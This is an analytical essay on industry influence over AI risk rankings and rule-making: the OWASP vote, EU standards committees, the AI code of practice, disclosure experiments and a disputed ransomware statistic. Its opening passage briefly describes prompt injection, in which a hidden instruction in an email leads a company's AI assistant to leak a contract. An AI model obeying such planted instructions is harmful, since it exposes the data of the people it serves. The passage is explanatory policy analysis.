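*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and companies' financial filings, warns that incident databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported cases and contain too many about large, English-speaking companies. Under-reporting can explain the gap only if it affects prompt injection more than other risks. It probably affects prompt injection more than misinformation. Journalists write about deepfakes of politicians, which are made to be seen by the public. But if a hidden instruction in an email makes a company's AI assistant leak a contract, the company may never notice, and if it does, it may prefer to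 keep quiet.

Another explanation is that 6,297 of the 6,639 incidents came from three public databases of software vulnerabilities, where an entry typically describes a flaw in a particular product that its maker can fix. Prompt injection is a more general weakness. A language model receives its instructions and the text it is working on through the same channel, and nobody has a reliable way to keep them apart. Databases of individual bugs will tend to miss prompt injection because most products share the weakness and no patch removes it.

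Sorting each incident into a single category makes this worse. Prompt injection is a method of attack, while several other entries describe the damage. If an attacker uses prompt injection to steal customer records, a classifier can reasonably file the incident under information disclosure, and it isn't counted as prompt injection. Lambros and Wilson found this confusion with hidden context exposure, which means revealing an application's secret instructions. Many real incidents involved both, and only 31 percent of the classifier's labels for hidden context exposure were correct. Their misinformation count has the opposite problem, because it includes many deepfakes that could equally belong under weaponised use or under attacks that use images and video.

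For newer risks, the simplest explanation for a low count of recorded attacks is that there has been little time to record them. Attacks on an AI agent's memory, for example, are so recent that a low count is weak evidence of how dangerous they are. Time doesn't explain a low count for prompt injection, which researchers were describing in 2022.

Finally, the survey ranks risks by importance, while the database ranks them by number of incidents. A rare attack that empties a bank's accounts should rank higher in importance than a common one that makes a chatbot swear, so the two lists would differ somewhat even with perfect records and completely independent experts.

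The gap doesn't show whether vendors biased the vote. Bad classification and missing reports could produce it on their own, and the interval for prompt injection's incident rank runs as high as fourth, which would make the gap small. The medical studies could compare panels that had company ties with panels that didn't, but nobody has published an equivalent comparison for the OWASP vote.

### What voters' affiliations could show

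Lambros and Wilson put their incident labels and code online, so outsiders can check that half of the work. Their paper does not say who the 29 or so respondents worked for. It identifies Lambros and Wilson by their roles at OWASP but doesn't mention Wilson's job at Exabeam.

Who the respondents were matters because the survey was so small. It combined their scores into a median rank, which protects against a few people with extreme views. But 15 of the 29 respondents are a majority, and a median doesn't protect against a majority with a shared interest.

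The project could publish each voter's type of employer without naming anyone. If buyers of security products, academics and vendors' employees all ranked prompt injection first, commercial interest would be a poor explanation for its position. The ranking would look much less like a consensus if only the vendors' employees put it first.

A risk-by-risk comparison would be more informative. For each risk, researchers would record which voters' employers sold protection against it, then check whether those voters ranked it higher than others did. This would separate commercial interest from a general tendency among vendors' staff to worry more, because a company that sells filters profits from different entries than one that scans code for flaws.

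With only 29 voters, a comparison of vendor employees with everyone else would be imprecise. In an invented example, 12 of 15 vendor employees put prompt injection in their top three, compared with 7 of the 14 other voters. The vendor employees are 1.6 times as likely to do so, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.9, so chance could explain the difference. Larger surveys or several years of combined votes would make the estimate more precise.

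Even a clear difference would not show that employers influence votes, because people who already think prompt injection is the most serious threat may take jobs at companies that fight it. The medical research has the same problem. The project could help separate the two explanations by tracking voters who change employers between editions. If someone moves from a university to a company that sells filters and then ranks prompt injection higher than before, while colleagues who stayed at the university don't, the new job is a more likely reason than a belief the voter already held.

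## AI safety rules drafted with the companies they govern

OWASP's list is not binding, but the European Union gives legal effect to some documents that AI companies help write. Critics of these arrangements often treat three claims as one. A company has access if its staff attend the meetings or can reach the people who decide. It has influence if the text would have been different without its involvement. The rule is worse if, because of that involvement, it protects people less well or costs more for the same protection. An engineer from an AI company who shows a committee that a proposed test doesn't work has influenced the text and probably improved it.

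A company's access to rule-makers is easier to document than its influence on the rules, because meetings have lists of participants, even if the public can't always see them. Evidence of influence has to come from successive drafts or from someone who took part in the drafting and is willing to talk. Judging whether that influence made a rule worse also requires some agreement about what the rule was for.

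### How a standard gets legal force

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but leaves most of the detail to technical standards. In 2023 the Commission formally asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and it amended the request in 2025, after the Act had become law. Working groups in their joint AI committee, JTC 21, write the drafts. National standards bodies appoint the experts who take part.

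When a draft is ready, anyone can comment on it through the national bodies, which then hold a formal vote. The Commission checks the final text against the Act and its own request. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Products that follow the standard are presumed to comply only after this reference is published.

A company can prove compliance without following the harmonised standard, but the European Ombudsman points out that following one can in practice be the only way to do so. For most high-risk systems, the company also assesses its own compliance, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A maker of recruitment software could therefore check its own product against a standard that one of its employees helped to draft.

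The wording of a standard matters most where it prescribes steps instead of results. If a standard tells a software maker to test for bias and try to reduce it, but sets no limit on how much may remain, the maker could comply and still sell software that favours men. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards usually focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. He also said that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

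When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026, it had not yet published a reference to any standard for the AI Act. The work was so late that CEN and CENELEC (2025) had adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed it up. Evidence about JTC 21 therefore mostly concerns who took part and what they argued for, rather than the quality of the finished standards.

### Who sits on JTC 21

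CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. It searched the social network LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added people whom other users described as involved and a few from sources such as conference profiles. It found 143 people:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
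| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together account for 78 people, or 55 percent. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms and nearly a quarter from American ones, including four from Microsoft and four from IBM. The totals depend on how representatives are counted. Euronews (2025) reported at least three from Google, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory lists one current employee and two recent former employees.

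The list is incomplete. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were involved, and the group could not confirm everyone who claimed to be a member. It saw no reason to think that people from one sector were more likely than others to advertise their membership. That seems optimistic, since a consultant looking for clients has more reason to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn than a civil servant does, though a large company might prefer its staff not to mention it.

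The European Commission cites a different result. In March 2025 the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. A representative of the European Trade Union Confederation chairs the task group, so it had no obvious motive to understate industry's presence. But the results are on a password-protected platform, and the Commission's reply gives neither the number of respondents nor a breakdown by category. Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

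Consultants could explain the whole difference. Someone who runs a one-person consultancy can truthfully tick "independent" on a form even if their main client is an AI developer. If all 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list ticked "independent", 54 of the 143 people would count as industry and 89 (62 percent) would not.

The missing experts could also explain it. Suppose there were exactly 200 experts, so that the LinkedIn search missed 57. If 22 of those 57 worked for companies or consultancies, the commercial share of the full committee would be exactly half, and with fewer than 22 it would be a minority. For that to happen, the missing experts would only have to be moderately less likely to hold commercial jobs than the ones the group found. The questionnaire may also be biased, because people who care about inclusiveness are probably more willing to answer questions about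 it. The membership may also have changed a little between the two counts.

The Commission says it doesn't have a list of the committee members' employers, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission therefore has to judge whether the committee represents a fair range of interests without knowing who most of its members work for.

Confidentiality rules make outside checks harder. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information from the process that isn't in the official minutes can't reveal other participants' identities or affiliations without their consent. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes only the commitment to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants", while the Commission's reply gives the full sentence. A separate rule keeps working documents inside the organisations, so the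 public can't read the minutes either. One participant from a nonprofit believed the rules were so broad that they couldn't even discuss who was on the committee.

### Seats, votes and drafting

Neither count measures influence, because most of the people on a standards committee write very little. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people keep track of the work and that "maximum five" write the standards. If three of those five worked for AI developers, it would hardly matter whether 45 or 55 percent of the listed members came from industry.

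National delegations cast the formal votes. A multinational can join the national body in each country where it has an office, which a small firm can't do. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position but can affect how firmly the delegation argues for it. A plenary meeting in February 2024 took place in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November.

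Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU-funded groups for consumers and workers also take part in the technical discussions but have no vote on the final text.

All of this is evidence of access, but the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer to showing influence. The Commission rejected this international standard for one of the Act's requirements. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a Microsoft employee edited the standard internationally and was also JTC 21's editor for the corresponding European work. An expert who sat on both committees recalled "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to adopt it in Europe.

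The standard defines risk as risk to the organisation that uses it, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a bank's credit software wrongly turned down many women, the bank could, under the organisational definition, weigh the likely cost of complaints against the profit from the software. Under the Act, the harm to the women counts even if none of them complains.

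European experts eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. The argument delayed the work by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies wanted such delays, but they offered no proof. Companies that sell worldwide also have an ordinary reason to prefer a single international standard, since complying with one set of rules costs less.

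Companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001, which would have been a worse rule for the AI Act's purposes. Microsoft's editor wasn't necessarily responsible for that weakness, because international standards normally use the same definition of risk and this one predated the Act. In Europe, the companies tried to influence the rules by promoting a text that already suited them, and the Commission stopped them. Other international texts may have had more success, since more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones.

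### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. She opened an inquiry on September 26. One of her concerns was a letter from that January, in which the European Commission (2025) said it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how the organisations produced them. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which require the Commission to monitor the work in detail.

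In its February 2026 reply, the Commission complained that critics had quoted the letter incompletely. It accepted a duty of "detailed monitoring" but maintained that the drafting was up to the standards organisations.

The Commission also defended keeping the process confidential. It argued that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only once its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the public's right to read the law doesn't extend to drafts and minutes. It added that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. People therefore get a clear right to read a standard only after the arguments over it have ended. The public enquiry comes earlier, but it gives people a completed draft without a record of who argued for what.

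Anjinho had also asked the Commission in the opening letter whether the standards organisations should have conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest and report any that arises later. The Commission rejected the idea in the same February reply, arguing that such a rule would keep companies that provide AI systems off the committee and deprive the process of "much needed technical industry expertise".

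With this answer, the Commission effectively concedes that developers on JTC 21 have a conflict of interest, since otherwise they could sign the declaration. It also treats the choice as all or nothing. Corporate Europe Observatory had cited the expert-group rules as a model, but it specifically asked for disclosure and better balance. Engineers could still take part if their employers were published. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

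By the spring, Anjinho was satisfied with much of the Commission's explanation of its oversight. But in an April 30 letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that important questions about transparency remained. The Court had required public access to finished standards but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. She asked to meet by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had the legal means to demand more openness.

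Anjinho closed the case on November 25, 2026, and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to bring in more civil society groups. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) led with that criticism.

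A finding of no maladministration means that the Commission did its job acceptably, but not that the committee is balanced or that companies had little influence on its drafts. The Ombudsman's suggestions aren't binding, but a change in the law could require committees to name their members' employers. The Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the current one on European standardisation, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for the technology policy group OpenForum Europe. The European Parliament and the member states could add this requirement to the new regulation.

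### The code for general-purpose models

The EU used a different arrangement for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission appointed 13 outside experts to chair the work and write a code of practice. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About 1,000 people and organisations took part, among them developers, academics and campaigners. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that sign get a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act.

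On paper, this arrangement keeps companies further from the text than JTC 21 does, because developers could comment but the 13 experts wrote it. However, developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, without other participants present. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, later argued that this gave them privileged access. Most of the 1,000 participants attended large online meetings, where they could do little more than submit questions and vote for other people's.

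The developers did have better access, because they would have to carry out the measures and knew which would work. But when a developer tells a chair in a small meeting that a requirement is impractical, the chair needs someone else there who can say whether that is true. One well-informed opponent in the meeting can do this better than written comments from a thousand people.

The same campaigners complained to the Ombudsman about the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS, contractors that helped the Commission run the process. They objected that firms with commercial interests in AI should not help organise the drafting of rules for it, and that the Commission had not dealt properly with the conflict. Contractors who arrange meetings and summarise comments can affect what the chairs hear. The complaint is about this opportunity for influence and doesn't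 identify any sentence that a contractor changed.

The successive drafts give better evidence, because anyone can compare them. One of the most disputed changes concerned the systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models) that every developer of such models must assess:

| Version | Large-scale illegal discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the main list of systemic risks |
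| Second draft, December 2024 | Still on the main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Moved to a list of further risks for developers to consider |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not among the four named risks, but developers must look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights |

The main list kept four risks: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers had lobbied throughout for a shorter, simpler code, and the third draft moved in their direction. The final version moved part of the way back after civil society groups and members of the European Parliament protested. Both sides seem to have influenced the text, although timing alone can't prove it.

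The change also had a legal argument in its favor, unrelated to lobbying. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, but even a fairly simple program can discriminate against job applicants. The Act's rules on high-risk systems already cover recruitment software. The third draft could seem tidier to someone who accepts this argument, but anyone who expects discrimination to spread from one model into thousands of products would consider it worse.

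Developers did not get everything they wanted. The final code requires outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it went beyond the Act. A company's public complaint is weak evidence that a rule is strict, since companies also complain to bargain, but Meta's refusal is stronger evidence because it gave up the legal convenience of signing. The exception for developers that can't find an evaluator may apply often, because few outsiders have the skills and access to do such tests.

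### The Commission's AI envoy

Companies can also influence rules through the officials and advisers around a regulator. In mid-2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, chose Jim Hagemann Snabe as the EU's first special envoy for industrial AI. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the post is unpaid and runs until March 31, 2027, and that 41 centre-left members of the European Parliament questioned the choice.

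According to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026), the Commission promised that Snabe would suspend his seats on several boards, including those of Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai, during the appointment. It also promised further measures to limit conflicts after he left the post. But the Commission saw no conflict in his role at Siemens, which he kept.

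Siemens's involvement is the hardest part of the arrangement to defend. In June, four campaign groups pointed out in The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026) that the company had recently lobbied EU institutions to exclude "sectoral AI" from the AI Act. The term covers AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as industrial machinery. Siemens makes such products, and an envoy for industrial AI can hardly avoid the question of how they are regulated. The groups also quoted the Commission's rules on special advisers, which require the appointing commissioner to ensure that "there is no conflict of interest" between an adviser's new duties and any outside activities.

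The Commission had told the Ombudsman in February that a rule of this kind would be unsuitable for JTC 21 because it would exclude people from companies that provide AI systems. The Commission already has such a rule for special advisers, and the dispute over Snabe is about whether the Commission applied it.

The campaigners also pointed out that Snabe sits on the boards of Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power generation for data centres, and the investment fund Temasek. One campaigner alleged that he owns shares worth millions of euros in AI companies (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). If so, suspending a board seat would not remove his financial interest, because the value of the shares would still depend partly on EU policy.

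The Commission did not answer the campaigners' letter, and on September 10 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry. At first she asked the Commission only to correct its failure to reply, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). The European Ombudsman's case file from November 12, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), lists the case under both transparency and the handling of conflicts of interest. Those labels describe the subject of the complaint and are not findings against the Commission or Snabe.

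Snabe's appointment as envoy gives someone with a large stake in AI policy regular access to the people who make it. Siemens could already influence them without an envoy. Haeck (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* that the company helped to secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules weeks before the appointment, so Snabe's advice as envoy can't have caused it. Nobody has yet pointed to a rule that changed because of that advice, but a conflict of interest can exist even if no rule changes.

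### Public comments on medical AI

In the United States, companies often take part in rule-making by commenting on proposals. In 2019 the Food and Drug Administration asked for comments on a proposal for regulating medical software that uses machine learning. Such software can change after the agency has approved it. For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours in scans might want to retrain it on new scans every few months. Under the proposal, the maker could describe the planned changes in advance and then make them without a new application each time.

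Researchers at the University of Oxford examined the 125 public comments and found that 79 (63 percent) came from people or organisations with financial ties to the industry. For most of the others, they could not tell whether the commenter had such ties, so the true share may be higher. Most comments cited no scientific research.

Anyone could send a comment in this case, but most commenters were companies, presumably because they had more to gain and could pay someone to write one. Patients don't know in advance whether a badly retrained program will miss their tumour, and few of them read regulatory proposals.

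But the 63 percent figure doesn't show that the comments changed anything. One commenter with a good argument may matter more than 79 who repeat the same request. The agency had also proposed the flexible approach before it received any of these comments, so the approach's later adoption is poor evidence that they had an effect. (Congress wrote the approach into law in 2022.) Researchers could measure influence by listing every difference between the proposal and the final guidance, then checking which commenters had asked for each change and which requests the agency had turned down.

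### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI, a private group that might have taken over some of a regulator's work, became the subject of a dispute. It brings together hospitals, universities and technology companies, including the Mayo Clinic, Duke University, Microsoft and Google. It writes guidance on the safe use of AI in medicine and proposed a national network of "assurance labs" to test AI products before hospitals used them. Officials from the Food and Drug Administration and another federal health agency sat on its board without a vote.

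The idea had practical appeal because many hospitals can't test AI products themselves and the government had no laboratories to do it. But some of the coalition's members develop medical AI, and some might have run the labs. Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that large companies and hospitals could end up judging their smaller competitors' products. For example, a start-up with a new program for reading heart scans might have had to pay for a test at an institution developing a rival program.

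Critics of JTC 21 fear that large companies will keep the rules weak. Here the fear was that established organisations would support demanding tests because they could afford them and newcomers couldn't. In both cases the companies with the most resources would benefit, so a regulator can't tell whether a proposal is self-interested from its strictness alone.

Until the federal officials left the board in 2024, the coalition's members had unusually good access to their own regulators. The Trump administration later made clear that it did not support the coalition. The coalition never gained the power to decide which products hospitals could use, and its critics did not identify a federal rule that it had made worse. They objected to the conflict of interest before it had done any visible damage, when it was still easy to remove.

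## Does disclosure protect readers?

Disclosing a conflict of interest helps specialists who look for bias, but it does much less for other readers. In experiments, advisers exaggerated more after disclosing that they stood to gain, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. A 2025 paper on ransomware named two employees of a security vendor on its title page, but news sites still repeated its main claim as fact.

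Yet disclosure is the one rule that almost everybody accepts. Every conflict-of-interest policy that Xun and colleagues reviewed required it, and it is much of what critics want from European standards committees, where many experts' affiliations are still hidden. It takes little effort and doesn't exclude anyone.

### What medical experts have to declare

The best-known declaration is a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors whose recommendations thousands of journals follow. Each author of a paper uses it to report who supported the work itself, with no time limit. Authors also report other interests from the previous 36 months, including grants, royalties, consulting and lecture fees, travel support, patents, shares, gifts of equipment, seats on advisory boards, and leadership roles, whether paid or unpaid.

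The disclosure form doesn't ask for amounts. Authors also decide for themselves which ties are relevant, and journals rarely check. Vincent's first statement of interests on sepsis, for example, was incomplete.

The United States therefore also makes companies report. Under a 2010 law, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, makers of drugs, medical devices and medical supplies must tell the government what they pay doctors and teaching hospitals. Since 2021 they have also had to report payments to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and a few other types of clinician. Doctors get 45 days to check and dispute their entries before the government publishes them in a database called Open Payments, where anyone can look up a doctor by name.

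The law originally let a company leave payments under $10 unreported unless those to the same doctor added up to more than $100 in a year. The limits rise with inflation and were about $13 and $135 in 2025.

The database omits some people who help write guidelines, such as experts who practise abroad and panel statisticians without a medical licence. It also generally omits what companies give to medical societies and patient groups, which is how opioid money reached one of the funders of WHO's guidance.

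Within those limits, researchers can now check experts' declarations against companies' payment reports, which the experts don't control. In 2017 Checketts, Sims and Vassar did this for 49 authors of American dermatology guidelines. Companies had reported payments to 40 of them, and 22 of those 40 had not disclosed their industry ties accurately. Some of these discrepancies may be innocent, because companies make mistakes and a guideline's rules may not require authors to declare a free meal. The study also covered only one specialty.

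Publishing the payments might also discourage them. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) summarises several studies of this, which had mixed results. The federal law had little effect on the average payment, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In states that published payments, the amounts fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. Perhaps doctors who had received little decided that a free meal wasn't worth being publicly listed. A Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of branded antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, but it also reduced prescriptions of the generic versions, so it isn't clear that patients got better treatment.

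None of this shows that readers make good use of what they learn. In one of the few tests with working experts, run at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, researchers randomly chose which peer reviewers would see the authors' disclosures before judging a manuscript. The disclosures had no effect on the reviewers' assessments, although the experiment was large enough to detect one. The reviewers may have thought the conflicts were harmless, or they may not have known how much to mark a paper down for a consulting fee.

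### The coin-jar experiment

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) provides the best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire. Cain's dissertation of the same title reports the design and results in full. Loewenstein also ran the lawsuit experiments that Dana describes.

The researchers randomly assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, which held between $10.01 and $27.06, and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, an adviser wrote down a suggested value, and the experimenter passed it to an estimator.

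Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and a note under their suggestion said so. Others earned more when the guess was too high, but the estimator didn't know this. The rest had the same incentive to push guesses too high, but a note in large, bold type disclosed it. All the advisers also gave the researchers a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could compare what advisers believed with what they recommended.

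| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy, disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
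| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more than twice as much when they had to disclose it. Disclosure did make the people they advised more sceptical. Their average guess was $3.35 below the advice without disclosure and $6.02 below it with disclosure. But this extra discount of $2.67 was smaller than the $4.00 increase in the advice, so their guesses still rose by $1.33.

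The increases in the advisers' exaggeration and in the estimators' errors were statistically significant. The changes in pay narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and chance could explain the rise in the estimators' guesses and the extra discounting.

In the table, the estimators who heard the most inflated advice had an average guess almost exactly equal to the jars' average value of $18.16. This is partly because high and low errors cancel out in an average. Guesses of $10 and $26 for an $18 jar average $18, though each is off by $8. Nearly everyone also underestimated the jars, so inflated advice could push a guess towards the truth. That probably explains why estimators whose advisers had undisclosed conflicts did no worse than those who got honest advice.

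Cain suggests two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers who expect listeners to discount what they say may exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel less guilty because the listener has been warned. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Listeners who know that a number is unreliable still don't know what the right number is. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States. They first showed the students a figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some students also read a warning that the figure's source wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the figures they saw, and the warnings made no significant difference.

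### Later experiments and their limits

To address the undervalued jars, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore ran a second experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Participants knew more about houses than about jars of coins. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, so advisers could gain or lose a reputation. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand.

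The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who earned more for accurate guesses suggested about $204,000 whether or not they disclosed this incentive. Those who earned more for high guesses suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it, so disclosure raised their already inflated advice by $19,000.

A later replication of the house experiment again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed. Like the original, it found little evidence that disclosure made listeners' guesses higher or less accurate. Listeners' losses from disclosure were clear only in the pooled results of the two experiments. The evidence that disclosure makes advice more biased is therefore fairly solid, but the harm to listeners is smaller and less certain than accounts of the coin jars often suggest.

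Disclosure can also pressure the person who hears it to follow the advice. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four experiments in which people trusted advice less after a disclosure but worried that rejecting it would look like an accusation. This pressure weakens when people can decide in private, so it probably matters little to someone reading a guideline alone, but it could matter a good deal on a panel. If a colleague has just declared a fee from a firewall company, a member who argues against firewalls may seem to be calling the colleague corrupt.

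Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, and *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews several of them. Koch and Schmidt found less bias when listeners learned the true answers and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found less bias when listeners could punish bad advice. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that the effect depends on what advisers think their profession expects. Disclosure reminds them of this, so it reduces bias where the norm is to put clients first and increases it where the norm is self-interest.

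Cain and Banker object that in these experiments a biased adviser was often plainly lying. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range for the true value, and many advisers suggested a number outside it. Once the listener learned the answer, the lie was obvious. In Church and Kuang's experiment, a listener who chose to punish bad advice could be certain the adviser deserved it. But a doctor who recommends a drug too often may sincerely believe in it, and the patient seldom finds out what would have happened on another drug.

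Cain co-wrote the experiments that this objection defends, but the objection seems right for most AI guidance. If a panel ranks prompt injection first and a customer buys a filter, the customer won't learn whether the money would have done more good elsewhere. Disclosure should work better when customers can check the advice. A vendor that claims its filter stops 99 percent of a public set of attacks has more to lose from exaggerating, because anyone with access to the filter can run the same test.

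Disclosure rules can also discourage experts from taking on conflicts in the first place. In experiments where advisers could turn down a conflicting incentive, many did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it, because turning it down let them tell listeners they had no conflict. A rule that embarrasses experts into refusing a consulting contract may do more good than one that helps readers take the contract into account. But an expert whose career is already in the industry can't remove the conflict by turning down a contract.

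Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had competitors and a reputation to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, and can make matters worse. This may hold for consultants, because customers can compare and replace them. The finding is less reassuring for a widely used list or an official standard, which has few rivals.

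### The claim that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) is a working paper on ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, issued it in April 2025. Two of its four authors worked at MIT. The others were Vidit Baxi, a co-founder of the security vendor Safe Security, and Sharavanan Raajah, one of its threat researchers. The title page listed all four authors' affiliations.

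The paper analysed about 2,800 ransomware attacks but didn't establish whether the attackers had used AI in any particular one. It listed criminal and state-backed groups that it classed as users of AI, then counted every attack by the ransomware groups on that list. All of a group's attacks that year would have counted even if one member had only once used a chatbot to polish an email. The body of the paper says, fairly carefully, that 80.83 percent of attacks "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI", but the summary makes a different claim, that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

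The evidence that the groups used AI was also weak. For Akira, the third most active group in the count, Siegel and colleagues cite a web page with the phrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title, but the attacks they counted were from 2024. They also describe WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, but these 2017 outbreaks spread through a known flaw in Windows.

The percentage also seems to leave out every ransomware group except ten. The paper gives 2,811 as the total number of recorded attacks and 2,272 as the number linked to AI, which works out to 80.83 percent. But another of its tables lists the 2024 attacks of ten "AI associated" groups, and these also add up to exactly 2,811. Without two of the groups, Play and Medusa, they add up to 2,272. If so, the percentage shows only that eight of the ten groups carried out four-fifths of the ten groups' attacks. Since the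 table's heading associates Play and Medusa with AI as well, the same method could have produced 100 percent.

### How the claim spread

In May 2025 Stuart Madnick, the centre's other co-director, told its members-only conference that AI now drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks, according to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *AI and Cybersecurity*. Baxi spoke there on a panel that Siegel moderated. In September the business school published an article headlined "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*.

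News sites covered it, often under headlines that mentioned only the university, such as Dataconomy's *MIT Sloan* (2025) and Mugglehead's *Eight out of 10 latest ransomware attacks are AI-powered, MIT says*. Readers who saw only those headlines could not tell that a vendor was involved.

But leaving out the vendor doesn't fully explain why the statistic went unchecked. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) named Safe Security as MIT's partner in the first sentence, then assured readers that "this statistic isn't theoretical". Sivesind, a trade journalist, knew about the tie but evidently saw no reason to check how the researchers had identified the use of AI.

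The security researcher Kevin Beaumont did check the findings, and TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes him calling them "almost complete nonsense". Beaumont said he monitored many of the groups, that the paper offered no evidence of their using AI, and that it called Emotet AI-driven although the malware had been gone for years. In a post quoted by Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he added that incident response firms still traced attacks to familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment.

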